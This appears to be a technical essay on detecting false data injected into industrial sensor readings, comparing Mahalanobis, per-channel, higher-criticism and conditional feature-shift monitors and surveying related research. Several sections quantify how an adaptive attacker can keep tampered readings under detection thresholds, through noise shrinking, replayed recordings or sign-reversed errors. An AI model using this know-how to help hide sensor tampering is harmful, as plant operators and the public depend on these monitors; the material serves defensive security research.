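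As a compromise, an operator who can name a few harmful directions can test each one separately and divide the false-alarm rate among them. With ten directions at 0.1% each, the limit for each rises from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations, and the monitor catches a perturbation of length 3 along any one of them about 46% of the time, however many channels there are. It gives no protection against a perturbation that moves none of the ten weighted sums, which matters if the operator's list omits a direction that can do damage. Perlman (2019), in *On the feasibility of parsimonious variable selection for Hotelling's $T^2$-test*, considers a related simplification, computing T² from a very small subset of the variables. The results suggest that in some cases this loses no power over a wide range of shifts, although Perlman calls the evidence fragmentary and incomplete.

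All these lengths are in whitened units. If the attacker is instead limited by raw length, with every channel in its own fixed unit, correlation can make detection harder. For general correlated noise, *Minimax estimation of functionals in sparse vector model with correlated observations* (2024) gives the raw length needed for detection as of order √‖Σ‖_F, where ‖Σ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix Σ. For uncorrelated channels with variance 1, this is again the fourth root of d. If every pair of these channels is instead almost perfectly correlated, it approaches √d, because the attacker can push all channels together along the direction in which they normally vary most.

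### Pooling readings

An attacker usually needs to keep a perturbation in place for some time, so the monitor has more than one chance to flag it. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) measures detection speed by the average run length, the mean number of readings up to the first alarm. For independent readings, this is one divided by the power. With 100 channels, a sustained perturbation of length 3 sets off its first alarm after 21 readings on average, compared with 100 when there is no perturbation, so an operator would see roughly five times as many alarms as usual. If λ is only 0.1 per reading, the share of readings flagged rises from 1% to about 1.02%, which nobody would notice.

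The monitor can do much better by averaging N readings before it computes the distance. Averaging divides the noise variance by N and leaves a constant shift unchanged. The score becomes

$$N\,(\bar x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\bar x-\mu)$$

which follows the same noncentral chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, but with Nλ in place of λ. With 100 channels the check needs a total of 36.6 to catch a shift half the time, so λ = 0.1 per reading takes 366 readings, about six minutes at one a second. Catching it 90% of the time takes about 624. A test that knew the direction would need only 54 readings for an even chance. Averaging in separate windows of 366 readings also cuts the number of decisions, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window means two or three false alarms a day instead of 864.

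Averaging the readings before squaring detects a constant shift much faster than squaring each reading's distance and then summing. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, tune a detector for control systems that sums the squared distances of the last ℓ readings. Its threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor per reading, so noise accumulates along with the signal. For the same constant shift, with 100 channels and λ = 0.1, summing the squares would take about 108,000 readings, or 30 hours, for an even chance of detection, compared with six minutes when averaging the readings first. Summing the squares works better if the perturbation keeps changing direction. If the attacker reverses its sign at every reading, the average is close to zero, but the mean of each squared distance is still higher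 by λ.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) note in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that the averaged test, which compares the length of the average with a threshold, needs on the order of √d/λ readings, and that no test can do better than this order. Estimating the shift itself takes on the order of d/λ readings, so an alarm can be reliable well before the data show which channels are responsible. In Aimoldin and colleagues' 256-dimensional example, detection is almost certain, but the best linear correction that deletes one direction still leaves about two thirds of the squared shift.

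Averaging assumes the same shift is present throughout the window. Canonne and colleagues warn that a single corrupted reading can fool the simple averaged test in high dimensions, even after a filter has removed readings of obviously abnormal length. The required window may also be longer than the attack. In Urbina and colleagues' pH experiment, the attack took less than three minutes against one monitor. Detectors that accumulate evidence continuously don't have to wait for a window to fill, but they are vulnerable to other attacks.

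### When the assumptions fail

The exact figures hold only if the covariance is known, the data are Gaussian, the readings are independent, and the attacker chooses δ without seeing the reading. In most plants, the attacker benefits if any of these conditions fails.

The test is less sensitive when the covariance is estimated. Perlman gives the distribution of the T² statistic under a shift as that of a noncentral chi-squared variable divided by an independent chi-squared variable, up to a constant. The denominator adds variation, so the threshold must be higher. With 51 Gaussian channels, a correct 1% threshold and a known covariance, the test catches a perturbation of length 5.2 half the time. That length rises to about 5.3 when the covariance is estimated from 1,000 independent training readings, 5.9 with 200 and 7.0 with 100.

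The diagonal covariance matrix, which *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) proposes for processes with few training readings, changes λ itself. When the two flow meters are each shifted by one standard deviation in opposite directions, λ falls from 40 to 2. A covariance inflated by drift or by several operating modes also lowers λ, since doubling the variance along a direction divides the Mahalanobis length of any perturbation in that direction by 1.4.

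Heavy tails increase the perturbation length needed for detection more than a modest shortage of data does. For t-distributed readings with ν = 10 and 51 channels, the threshold that gives a true 1% false-alarm rate is about 168 instead of 77, and the length caught half the time rises from 5.2 to about 11. All channels share a random factor, so the spread of scores for normal readings grows in proportion to d instead of √d, and the length needed for a single reading grows as √d. With 1,000 channels, that length is about 48, compared with 10.4 for Gaussian data. Light tails reduce the length needed. If the whitened components were independent and uniformly distributed, it would be about a fifth shorter than in the Gaussian case when there are many channels.

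Averaging restores some of the Gaussian behaviour. *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020) shows that a test on many readings can achieve the d^(1/4)/√n rate without Gaussian data, given some conditions on the moments of the distribution. *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) describes a test that allows for an attack that changes the variability of the readings as well as their mean. It averages two separate batches and multiplies the averages together channel by channel. The products sum to roughly zero in normal operation, but a constant shift moves both averages in the same direction, which makes the sum positive. The test needs a number of readings of order √d/λ, whatever the covariance of the shifted data. These results show how the requirement grows with d but don't give the constants, so they don't yield a table like the one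 above for non-Gaussian sensors.

Dependence between successive readings mostly makes pooling less effective. If 99% of each deviation carries over from one second to the next, an average needs about 199 times as many readings to reach the same precision, so the six-minute window becomes about 20 hours. Noise that persists for the whole window is worse, because averaging cannot remove it. If a slowly changing offset accounts for 1% of the variance in every whitened direction, no average can multiply λ by more than 100. A shift with λ = 0.1 then has an effective value of at most 10, which a 100-channel monitor catches about 5.5% of the time. Aimoldin and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to remove the difference between a clinical sleep recorder and a wearable headband that 100 people had worn on the same night. Even 128 recordings from one person left about 70% of the difference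 for new people, whereas adding people kept reducing it.

The usual remedy for dependent readings, which the review of statistical process monitoring also recommends, is to forecast each reading from the previous ones and monitor the forecast error. This makes an abrupt attack easier to detect and a sustained one harder. With 99% carry-over, the standard deviation of the forecast errors is 0.14 times that of the readings. A sudden perturbation of length 3 therefore has a length of 21 in the first forecast error, so detection is practically certain even with 1,000 channels. From the next reading on, the forecast includes 99% of the perturbation, and its length in each error falls to 0.21. An attacker who introduces the perturbation gradually can avoid the large first error.

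## What per-channel monitors miss and what joint monitors miss

Suppose two channels each have mean 0 and variance 1 in normal operation, with a correlation of 0.9. Setting each channel's limits at 2.81 standard deviations either side of its mean keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 1%. The readings (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass, and a per-channel monitor can't tell them apart because each channel is two standard deviations from its mean in both.

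As with the two flow meters, the covariance matrix has one large eigenvalue, 1.9, which is the variance in the direction where both channels rise together, and one small one, 0.1, for the direction where they move apart. Both readings have a squared length of 8, so

$$D^2(2,2) = \frac{8}{1.9} \approx 4.2, \qquad D^2(2,-2) = \frac{8}{0.1} = 80$$

The 1% threshold for two channels is 9.2. The first reading is ordinary, but the second is almost nine standard deviations from the mean in a direction where normal readings hardly vary.

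On a plot of one channel against the other, per-channel limits accept a square and the D² threshold accepts a narrow ellipse with 40% of the square's area, so readings in at least 60% of the square would set off the joint monitor. But the tips of the ellipse extend beyond the square. The reading (2.9, 2.9) has a D² of 8.9, so it passes the joint monitor and fails both per-channel limits. Each monitor misses readings that the other catches, and the difference grows with the number of channels.

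### Changes in dependence alone

A per-channel monitor uses only each channel's marginal distribution, which is its distribution when the other channels are ignored. The monitor therefore can't detect an attack that changes how the channels depend on one another but leaves every marginal distribution the same, whatever limits are set for each channel and however many readings the monitor collects.

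Suppose an attacker replaces the second channel with values drawn at random from its own normal history. Each channel still crosses its limits as often as before. D² flags about 35% of the altered readings, so the joint monitor would usually raise an alarm within a few seconds. This detection rate depends on the strong correlation between the two channels. At a correlation of 0.3, D² would flag only 1.8% of the altered readings, hardly more than the 1% of normal readings it flags.

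On a drone, Lin and colleagues compared D² on two strongly dependent channels with D² on channels known to be independent. On a second normal flight, the dependent pair gave false alarms 0.17% of the time and the independent channels 34%. One likely reason is that relations between channels change less from flight to flight than the channels' levels do. The comparison covers one aircraft and one hand-picked set of independent channels, so the size of the gap may not generalise. Some useful relations are hard to guess in advance. On a ground robot, Lin and colleagues' search for dependent channels found an unexpected link between two sonars, which later helped to detect faults.

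A sensor frozen at a plausible value escaped the joint monitor. Applying D² to the change from each reading to the next raised an alarm only just before the freeze ended. Freezing a channel changes how it varies over time, and a monitor that scores single readings doesn't measure this, whether it tests the channels separately or jointly.

### One large shift among many channels

A per-channel monitor on 100 channels makes 100 tests on every reading. If the channels were independent and each had limits at three standard deviations, about 24% of normal readings would set off at least one alarm. The operator needs a multiple-testing correction. The simplest is Bonferroni, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the channels. For an overall rate of 1%, each channel gets 0.01%, which widens its limits to 3.89 standard deviations. The correction is valid for any dependence between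 channels, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. With strongly correlated channels it is stricter than necessary, since many of their false alarms coincide.

Now let an attacker shift one channel by 5 standard deviations. The per-channel monitor catches this 87% of the time and D² only 26% of the time, because D² adds in the noise of the 99 channels that the attacker left alone. If the attacker spreads a perturbation of the same whitened length evenly over more channels, the noncentrality stays at 25 and so does the power of D², but the per-channel monitor soon becomes the weaker of the two:

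| Channels shifted | Shift in each (standard deviations) | Caught by per-channel limits | Caught by D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 87% | 26% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 30% | 26% |
| 25 | 1 | 5.4% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 26% |

An attacker who can write to only one channel is limited to the case in the top row, where per-channel limits are the better defence, but an attacker with access to the whole plant can choose the case in the bottom row.

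### Sparse and dense shifts

Statisticians call a shift sparse if it affects few channels and dense if it affects many. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares two tests that match the two monitors. The sum-of-squares test adds up the squared deviations, as D² does for independent channels, and the maximum test uses only the largest deviation, as per-channel limits do. The shift in a single channel that the maximum test can reliably detect is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations, which grows far more slowly with the number of channels d than the d^(1/4) rate for the sum-of-squares test. With 1,000 channels and a 1% false-alarm rate, the maximum test detects a shift of 4.4 standard deviations half the time, while D² reaches the same detection rate only when the shift is 10.4 standard deviations.

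According to their theory, when d is large and the shifts are of similar size, the sum-of-squares test is essentially optimal if the attacker shifts more than about √d channels, and the maximum test is essentially optimal if the attacker shifts fewer than about d^(1/4). Between those numbers, neither test is optimal. This range is roughly 3 to 10 shifted channels for a plant with 100 channels, and 6 to 32 for one with 1,000.

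Higher criticism covers this gap. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at every possible limit t and keeps the largest excess:

$$HC = \max_{t>0}\; \frac{N(t) - d\,p(t)}{\sqrt{d\,p(t)\,(1-p(t))}}$$

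N(t) is the number of channels more than t standard deviations from their means, and p(t) is the chance that a normal channel deviates that far. With 1,000 independent channels, p(2) is about 0.045, so N(2) should be about 45, with a standard deviation of about 6.6. If N(2) is 75, the count is about 4.5 of its standard deviations too high, even if no single channel deviates enough to stand out.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, proved that as the number of independent tests grows, higher criticism detects every sparse shift that any test could detect, except those exactly on the boundary of detectability. It doesn't need to know how many channels have shifted or by how much. They found that the most informative limit is often twice the size of the shift. Few readings from normal or shifted channels lie that far out, but a larger proportion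 of those that do come from shifted channels. They also showed that controlling the false discovery rate, a popular alternative to Bonferroni that limits the expected share of flagged channels that are normal, does no better here than the maximum test.

These results are for very large numbers of tests, and sensor networks are small by that standard. Donoho and Jin tabulated the excess that higher criticism should find for two sizes of shift. For the smaller shift, even ten billion tests did not raise the excess above the value that pure noise typically produces. They also found that the most extreme reading can dominate the statistic in moderate samples, so they recommend a version that leaves out the most extreme deviations. For a plant with a few hundred channels, higher criticism probably adds little to the other two tests combined. It may be more useful for large collections of data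 streams in which a few change at an unknown time, which is the problem *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) applies it to.

### Running both monitors

An operator who doesn't know how many channels an attacker will shift can run per-channel limits and D² side by side, each at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The combined rate is then at most 1%, whatever the dependence between them. With 100 independent channels, the pair catches the shift of 5 standard deviations in one channel about 83% of the time, compared with 87% for per-channel limits alone. It catches the shift of 0.5 standard deviations in every channel about 20% of the time, compared with 26% for D² alone. Halving a monitor's false-alarm rate lets the attacker's shift grow by only 4% to 6% for the same chance of detection by that monitor. Running only the wrong monitor reduces detection much more,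 from 87% to 26% for the single-channel shift and from 26% to 3.5% for the shift in every channel.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* that with many channels, the sum of squares and the largest square are nearly independent in normal operation, so the two tests seldom raise the same false alarm. This holds even for correlated channels, as long as no correlation is too close to 1 and no channel is strongly correlated with too many others. They combine the tests by taking the smaller of the two p-values, where a p-value is the chance that normal data would score at least as high. The combined test is at least as powerful as either test alone run at half the false-alarm rate.

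In simulations with 200 to 600 channels and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, the combined test had a false-alarm rate between 3.9% and 6.9%, against a target of 5%. A rival test related to higher criticism stayed below the target, at 1.9% to 4.4%, so it lost some power. Two meters on one pipe can violate the condition on correlations, but splitting the false-alarm rate in half is still safe in that case.

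Other ways of merging the two p-values may work better. *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) found that Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms, usually had more power in simulations than taking the smaller one. *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) reports a similar advantage for the Cauchy combination.

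### Testing each channel against the others

A monitor can also examine one channel at a time and still use the correlations, by predicting each channel from all the others and testing the prediction error. In the two-channel example, the best prediction for the second channel is 0.9 times the first, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.44. For the reading (2, −2), the prediction is 1.8 and the error is −3.8, or 8.7 standard deviations. For (2, 2), the error is only about half a standard deviation. This test is well suited to detecting an attacker who can write to only one channel, because the true readings in the other channels limit which false values are plausible.

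In *Feature Shift Detection* (NeurIPS 2020), Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye develop this idea into a test on batches of readings, meant to detect an attack and identify the compromised sensors. They assume the attacker can read and write some of the sensors but cannot read the rest. The best such an attacker can do, they argue, is to reproduce the compromised sensors' usual distribution, for example by looping the previous day's data. They simulate this by shuffling a compromised sensor's values among the readings in a batch, which preserves the sensor's marginal distribution but removes any relationship between its values and those of the other sensors.

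The test compares a reference batch with a new one. For each sensor, it asks whether the conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of that sensor given the values of all the others, has changed. Their preferred version fits a density model p to the reference batch and q to the new one, and computes for sensor j

$$\gamma_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial \log q(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

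with the average taken over readings from both batches. For a Gaussian model, each derivative is minus the error in predicting channel j from the others, divided by the variance of that error. The statistic therefore measures how far the two models disagree about the relation between channel j and the rest. One calculation gives the derivatives for all sensors at once, which makes the method fast. To set the threshold, they pool the two batches, repeatedly draw pairs of new batches from the pool, and record how large γ becomes when there is no real difference. They use a 5% false-alarm rate with a Bonferroni correction across the sensors.

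### Results on simulated sensors

The simulated network had 25 sensors, linked in four different patterns. Kulinski and colleagues gave each sensor a U-shaped distribution so that the Gaussian model would not fit too conveniently. They varied the mutual information between a sensor and the others, a measure of how much the others reveal about it. Measured in nats, the usual unit, a value of 0.2 would mean for Gaussian data that the other sensors explain about a third of a sensor's variance, and 0.01 that they explain about 2%. Half of the trials contained an attack on one sensor, and a detection counted only if the test also named the right sensor. Precision in this table is the share of alarms that were correct:

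| Mutual information | Precision of the conditional test | Recall of the conditional test | Recall of the marginal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The marginal test compares each sensor only with its own history, so it found essentially nothing when the attacker copied that history. The conditional test took 0.044 seconds. A version that used nearest neighbours instead of a density model took 2.2 seconds, and its best precision was only 0.65.

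These precision figures depend on half the trials being attacks. If one batch in a thousand contained an attack and the test had its intended 5% false-alarm rate, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, even with a recall of 0.96.

When the attacker compromised more sensors, the attack became slightly easier to detect, but the test became worse at identifying which ones were compromised. With three compromised sensors and a mutual information of 0.2, Kulinski and colleagues detected every attack but identified only 50% to 81% of the compromised sensors, depending on how the sensors were linked. In a simulated stream whose sensors were all linked to one another, increasing the batch size from 200 to 1,000 readings raised the share of compromised sensors identified from 21% to 76%. Kulinski and colleagues suggest starting with batches of about 500 readings, which would take more than eight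 minutes to collect at one reading a second.

### Results on real data

Kulinski and colleagues then simulated the same attack on three sets of real measurements: household energy use, gas sensors in a home, and daily COVID-19 deaths in the ten US reporting areas with the most deaths. With the readings in their original order, the basic test raised an alarm in every trial on all three data sets, whether or not there was an attack, because the measurements drifted so much that any two successive batches looked different.

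Setting the threshold from pairs of successive batches in held-out normal data, to allow for ordinary drift, reduced recall to 9% on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and zero on the COVID-19 data. A more flexible density model raised recall on the energy data to 63%, with a precision of 55%. Since half of the trials were attacks, it must also have flagged at least half of the normal trials, which is not much better than guessing.

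When Kulinski and colleagues shuffled the readings in time, which removes the drift but preserves the relations between sensors, recall with the drift-adjusted threshold rose to 96%, 100% and 83%. The relations were therefore strong enough to reveal the attack, but drift had hidden it. They conclude that without further assumptions it is difficult, and sometimes impossible, to tell a harmless shift from an adversarial one. They suggest models that account for time but did not test any.

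Later work has mostly tried to identify the altered channels more accurately. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) trains a classifier to tell new readings from reference readings, then checks which channels the classifier relied on. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) describe existing methods as either inaccurate or too slow for large data sets. In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, they train one neural network on many data sets so that it can find altered channels in a new data set without retraining.

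The simulated attack is also weaker than some real ones. Shuffling destroys every relation between the compromised sensor and the others, but in a plant with a daily cycle, a recording looped at the right time of day would preserve some of those relations. Kulinski and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls several correlated sensors could change them together and defeat the test. An attacker who replayed a recording of every sensor in the plant would preserve all the conditional distributions as well as the marginal ones.

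## Adversarial inputs that stay inside the training distribution

An attacker who reads the channels before changing them can fit the perturbation δ to each reading x. An attacker who also knows the monitor's mean, covariance and threshold can compute the score of x + δ before sending it, and will send only readings that pass. The threshold still limits how much harm these readings can do.

### The most harmful change to a linear model

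Suppose a linear model with weights g converts the channels into an output gᵀx, such as an estimate of the chlorine dose in treated water. The attacker wants to raise this output as far as possible with a perturbation of whitened length ε. After whitening, the permitted perturbations fill a sphere of radius ε, and the best choice points along the whitened weights. In the original units this gives

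$$\delta^{*} = \frac{\varepsilon\,\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}}, \qquad g^{\top}\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}$$

The last square root is the standard deviation of the model's output on normal readings. A perturbation of whitened length ε can therefore move the output by at most ε of these standard deviations, regardless of the number of channels.

*SHERLOC* (2026) states the same problem for linear models with several outputs, and lets the attacker work from an estimate of the model. For a single output, an attacker who optimises against the estimated weights does a fraction of the maximum harm equal to the correlation between the estimated and true models' outputs on normal data. If the correlation is 0.9, the attacker does 90% of the maximum harm, so keeping the exact weights secret gives little protection.

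Because of the factor Σ in the formula, the attacker also changes channels that the model ignores. For example, if a model uses only the first of the two flow meters, which have a correlation of 0.95, the best perturbation raises the first meter by ε standard deviations and the second by 0.95ε, which keeps the two consistent. With a whitened length of 3, this moves the output by three standard deviations. An attacker who can't write to the second meter can move the output by only 0.94 standard deviations for the same length.

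An attacker who instead limits the raw size of the perturbation may choose a very different direction. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) shows that the small change that most reduces the Gaussian likelihood of a reading at the mean lies along the direction in which normal data vary least. For the flow meters, this change pushes the readings apart, which also raises D² fastest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the adversarial vulnerability of a simple Gaussian classifier to this mismatch between raw length and Mahalanobis distance. A Mahalanobis check may therefore catch many oblivious attacks that keep the raw change small, but an adaptive attacker moves along directions in which normal readings already vary.

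D² can be least sensitive in the directions that matter to a model. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined 512 internal features of a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. A classifier using only the nine principal components with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512, while one using the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate. But those 503 components were better for detecting unfamiliar images, in this case photographs of house numbers. D² over them had an AUROC of 0.94, as good as the full score, compared with 0.88 over the first nine. The experiment didn't measure detection of attacks, but it shows that a monitor can get most of its sensitivity from variation that hardly affects the model's answer.

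### A bound that holds for linear models

For a linear model, the Mahalanobis check limits how far an accepted reading can move the output. Every accepted reading has a D² no greater than the threshold, so the output can differ from its normal mean by at most the square root of the threshold, measured in standard deviations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this limit is 8.8 standard deviations with 51 channels and 33.3 with 1,000. If the estimated chlorine dose is normally 2.0 mg per litre with a standard deviation of 0.02, any accepted reading of 51 channels gives an estimate between 1.82 and 2.18 mg per litre.

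This limits how far the estimate can stray from normal, but not how far it can be from the true dose. In a concealment attack, the attacker wants the estimate to look normal whatever the true dose is. The limit also loosens if drift has inflated the monitor's covariance.

*Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives an extreme example of what can go wrong when the limit on the attacker doesn't match the data. In the example, two uncorrelated channels have equal variance, but the attacker can change the first far more easily than the second. The first channel carries little information, so a robust model would ignore it. Ordinary gradient descent, the usual training method, scales both weights by the same factor and so never drops the first. The resulting worst-case error can be arbitrarily many times the lowest achievable.

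### Steep models and nearby boundaries

When a linear model is sensitive to a change in some direction, its output also varies more on normal readings, so the bound accounts for that sensitivity. But a nonlinear model can be almost flat over most normal readings and very steep just beyond them.

Suppose a controller shuts down a pump whenever a weighted sum of the channels is more than four standard deviations above its mean. If the sum is Gaussian, normal readings cause a shutdown about three times in 100,000. If a shutdown counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the output has a standard deviation of about 0.0056. A perturbation with a Mahalanobis length slightly above 4 can push an average reading across the boundary, which changes the output by about 178 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis check still limits the weighted sum, but that limit is not a useful measure of the harm.

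Researchers can sometimes prove a bound for a nonlinear model. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) adapts a method that certifies that no perturbation within a given region changes a neural network's decision. When Mahalanobis distance limits the region, the certificate includes a penalty of the same form as the linear worst case, with a vector computed backwards through the network in place of g. For a spam-account detector with 31 features, trained on perturbations of this kind, the method certified 81.3% of 1,000 spam accounts against perturbations of Mahalanobis length up to 0.3. A chi-squared check on 31 channels with a 1% false-alarm rate would let a typical reading move by about 4.6, roughly fifteen times as far, so the certificate covers only a small part of what the check would accept.

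### Room under the threshold

An attacker's room to perturb a reading undetected depends on the gap between its squared Mahalanobis distance, D², and the detector's threshold. With 1,000 channels, a typical D² is about 1,000 and the 1% threshold is about 1,107. If the perturbation is at right angles to the reading's existing deviation, measured after whitening, its squared length adds to D². It can therefore have a length of up to √107, or about 10 standard deviations, without raising an alarm.

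An attacker who can write to every channel can make more room by removing noise from the rest of the reading. Shrinking all the other components by 10% lowers their sum of squares by 19%. In the extreme case, every other component is exactly at its mean, and the harmful component can use the whole threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attacker can move the harmful component this far, in standard deviations:

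| Channels (d) | Other components unchanged | Other components shrunk by 10% | Other components at their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 33.3 |

The first of these distances grows roughly as the fourth root of d, as does the length of a fixed perturbation that the check catches half the time. The last distance grows as the square root of d.

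A lower limit on D² removes some of this freedom. With 1,000 channels and the 1% false-alarm rate split equally between the two sides, the check accepts D² values from 889 to 1,119. It then flags a reading with every channel at its mean, which has a D² of 0. It also flags a reading that is 10 standard deviations out in the harmful direction with no noise in any other direction, which has a D² of 100. A reading 33 standard deviations out with no other noise still passes, because its D² is about 1,100.

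A separate limit on each principal component catches that last reading if the harmful direction is one of those components. For an overall false-alarm rate of 1% across 1,000 components, each limit is 4.4 standard deviations. With both kinds of limit, the attacker has to leave realistic noise in the reading and can't move far along any single principal component.

The harmful direction may be a combination of many components. Suppose it weights all 1,000 equally. In a normal reading, about half the components are positive and half negative, so they largely cancel. If the attacker makes every component positive without changing its size, D² stays the same and every component stays within its limits, but the reading moves to about 25 standard deviations out in the harmful direction. An operator who knew which weighted sum to monitor could catch this by setting a separate limit on it.

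### The limit on any detector

Tampered readings that pass one test may fail another. Suppose every tampered reading in the 1,000-channel example has a D² of exactly 1,100. The original check flags none of them, but a second rule that flags scores between 1,095 and 1,107 catches them all and adds only about 0.9 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. To evade every possible test, the attacker has to match the whole distribution of normal readings.

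The total variation distance measures how nearly the attacker has done so. If P is the distribution of normal readings and Q that of tampered ones, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of readings. A detector of single readings amounts to a set A of readings that it flags. Its false-alarm rate α is P(A) and its power is Q(A), so

$$\text{power} = Q(A) \le P(A) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

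If tampered and normal readings have identical distributions, a detector flags tampered readings exactly as often as normal ones. This is true of detectors based on Mahalanobis distance (D²), reconstruction error or any neural network, regardless of the amount of training data.

If an attacker shifts Gaussian sensor readings by a fixed vector of whitened length 0.1, the total variation distance between the clean and tampered distributions is about 0.04. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that examines one reading at a time can therefore catch at most 5% of the tampered readings. Even the Neyman–Pearson test designed for that exact shift catches only about 1.3%.

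The same inequality also limits the attacker. If an extreme output occurs in 0.01% of normal readings, and the tampered readings are within a total variation distance of 0.05 of normal, the attacker can produce that output in at most 5.01% of the tampered readings. An attacker who needs a constantly extreme output therefore cannot match normal operation, but one who wants to hide an overflow can, because the false readings only have to be ordinary readings that are untrue at that moment. Replaying every channel, which researchers have tested on water-system data, comes close to this.

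The limit applies to readings taken one at a time. If an attacker replays randomly chosen past readings, each one is genuine, but the reported tank level will jump from second to second in a way that a real tank's level could not. Replaying a recording in its original order avoids most of these jumps.

An attacker can sometimes match the distribution without a recording. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (Chattopadhyay and Mitra, 2018) describes an attack from earlier work that reverses the sign of a control system's prediction errors. The errors keep the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution, so the chi-squared test's detection probability doesn't change.

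### Errors among perfectly normal inputs

A model can also give a wrong answer on a reading that is normal in every respect. Normal data occupies a thin region that machine learning researchers call the data manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is an input within this region that an attacker found by searching for inputs the model gets wrong.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial inputs that stay on the data manifold, using a case where they knew the manifold exactly. Their data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and they trained a neural network to classify which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving along the sphere from a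 random starting point, so every point they tried was on the manifold and had a known label. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

In whitened units, 0.18 is about four standard deviations. The search never changes a point's distance from the centre, so a Mahalanobis monitor fitted to the inner sphere would give the original and adversarial points the same D², and no upper or lower limit on the score could separate them.

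Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on the sphere must be nearby unless they are extremely rare. If the model has accuracy p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so in whitened units the limit is roughly Φ⁻¹(p). That is about 2.3 standard deviations for a model with 99% accuracy and 6.0 for one that errs once in a billion inputs. With 1,000 channels, a typical reading has about 10 standard deviations of room, so even a very accurate model could have errors within reach if its data were distributed this way.

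A simpler network shows how such errors arise. It computes a weighted sum of squares, the same form as D², and is correct on every point if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. Trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, even though most of its weights were outside that range. The errors from the wrong weights average out for a random point, but an attacker can move the point along a direction whose weight is wrong. With 50 million training points, all the weights were correct and the network had no adversarial examples.

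A model can even ignore much of its input and remain accurate. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that a classifier for 2,000-dimensional spheres could ignore 62% of the dimensions and err only about once in 10¹⁴ points. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an attack on such classifiers. The attack takes a point on the outer sphere, shrinks the part that the classifier uses until the answer changes, then stretches the ignored part until the point is back on the outer sphere.

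### How far the sphere results carry over

The spheres are an unusually uniform data set, and real data may behave differently. Gilmer and colleagues' search found no errors below 100 dimensions, though errors may still have existed. For images of handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The digit data are stretched along a few directions, so geometry alone doesn't force errors to be as close as they are in practice.

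*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) raises a related objection to such impossibility proofs in general. Their bounds become too weak to imply anything if most of the data for each class lie in small regions, and a robust classifier may exist if those regions are also well separated. Plant readings fill only a thin part of their space, so the objection probably applies to them too.

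Even on the spheres, the errors come from how people train the networks. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a nearly perfect classifier that resists attack and needs only a modest amount of data. The classifier links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. In high dimensions, this links almost all points on the inner sphere to one another and leaves almost all points on the outer sphere isolated.

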